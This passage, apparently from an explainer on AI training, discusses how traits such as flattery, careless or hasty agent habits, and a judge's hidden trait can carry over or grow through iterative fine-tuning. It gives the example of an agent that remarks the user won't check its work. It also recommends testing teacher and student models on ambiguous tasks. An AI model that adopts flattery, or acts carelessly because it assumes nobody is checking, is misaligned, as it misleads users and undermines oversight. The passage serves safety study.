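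Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found a similar result without a filter. They gave models traits such as flattery or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly fine-tuned the original model on the latest version's outputs. The traits mostly persisted or faded, and grew reliably only when each round continued from the previous weights and trained the model to prefer its recent outputs to those of the original.

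The protection fails if the context changes. A developer might sample thoughts with a prompt that says "finish the task whatever happens" and leave that instruction out of the training examples. The agent could then learn that attitude as its default, as in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment. The protection also fails if the developer trains a different version of the model. If a later version has lost the checkpoint's careless attitude to waterproof jackets, training it on the checkpoint's thoughts could bring that attitude back. And if hasty thoughts match the recorded click more often than careful ones, the filter makes haste more common.

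A judge that reads the thoughts would catch the remark about the user not checking, but it could introduce its own habits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student that trained only on its own outputs picked up a judge's hidden trait through the judge's scores alone.

Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations. For a screen agent, these are tasks where a habit would change what it clicks, such as a full disk where it can either archive old files or delete them. The developer would run the original model, the checkpoint and the trained agent on the same tasks, using the system prompt the agent will have when deployed.
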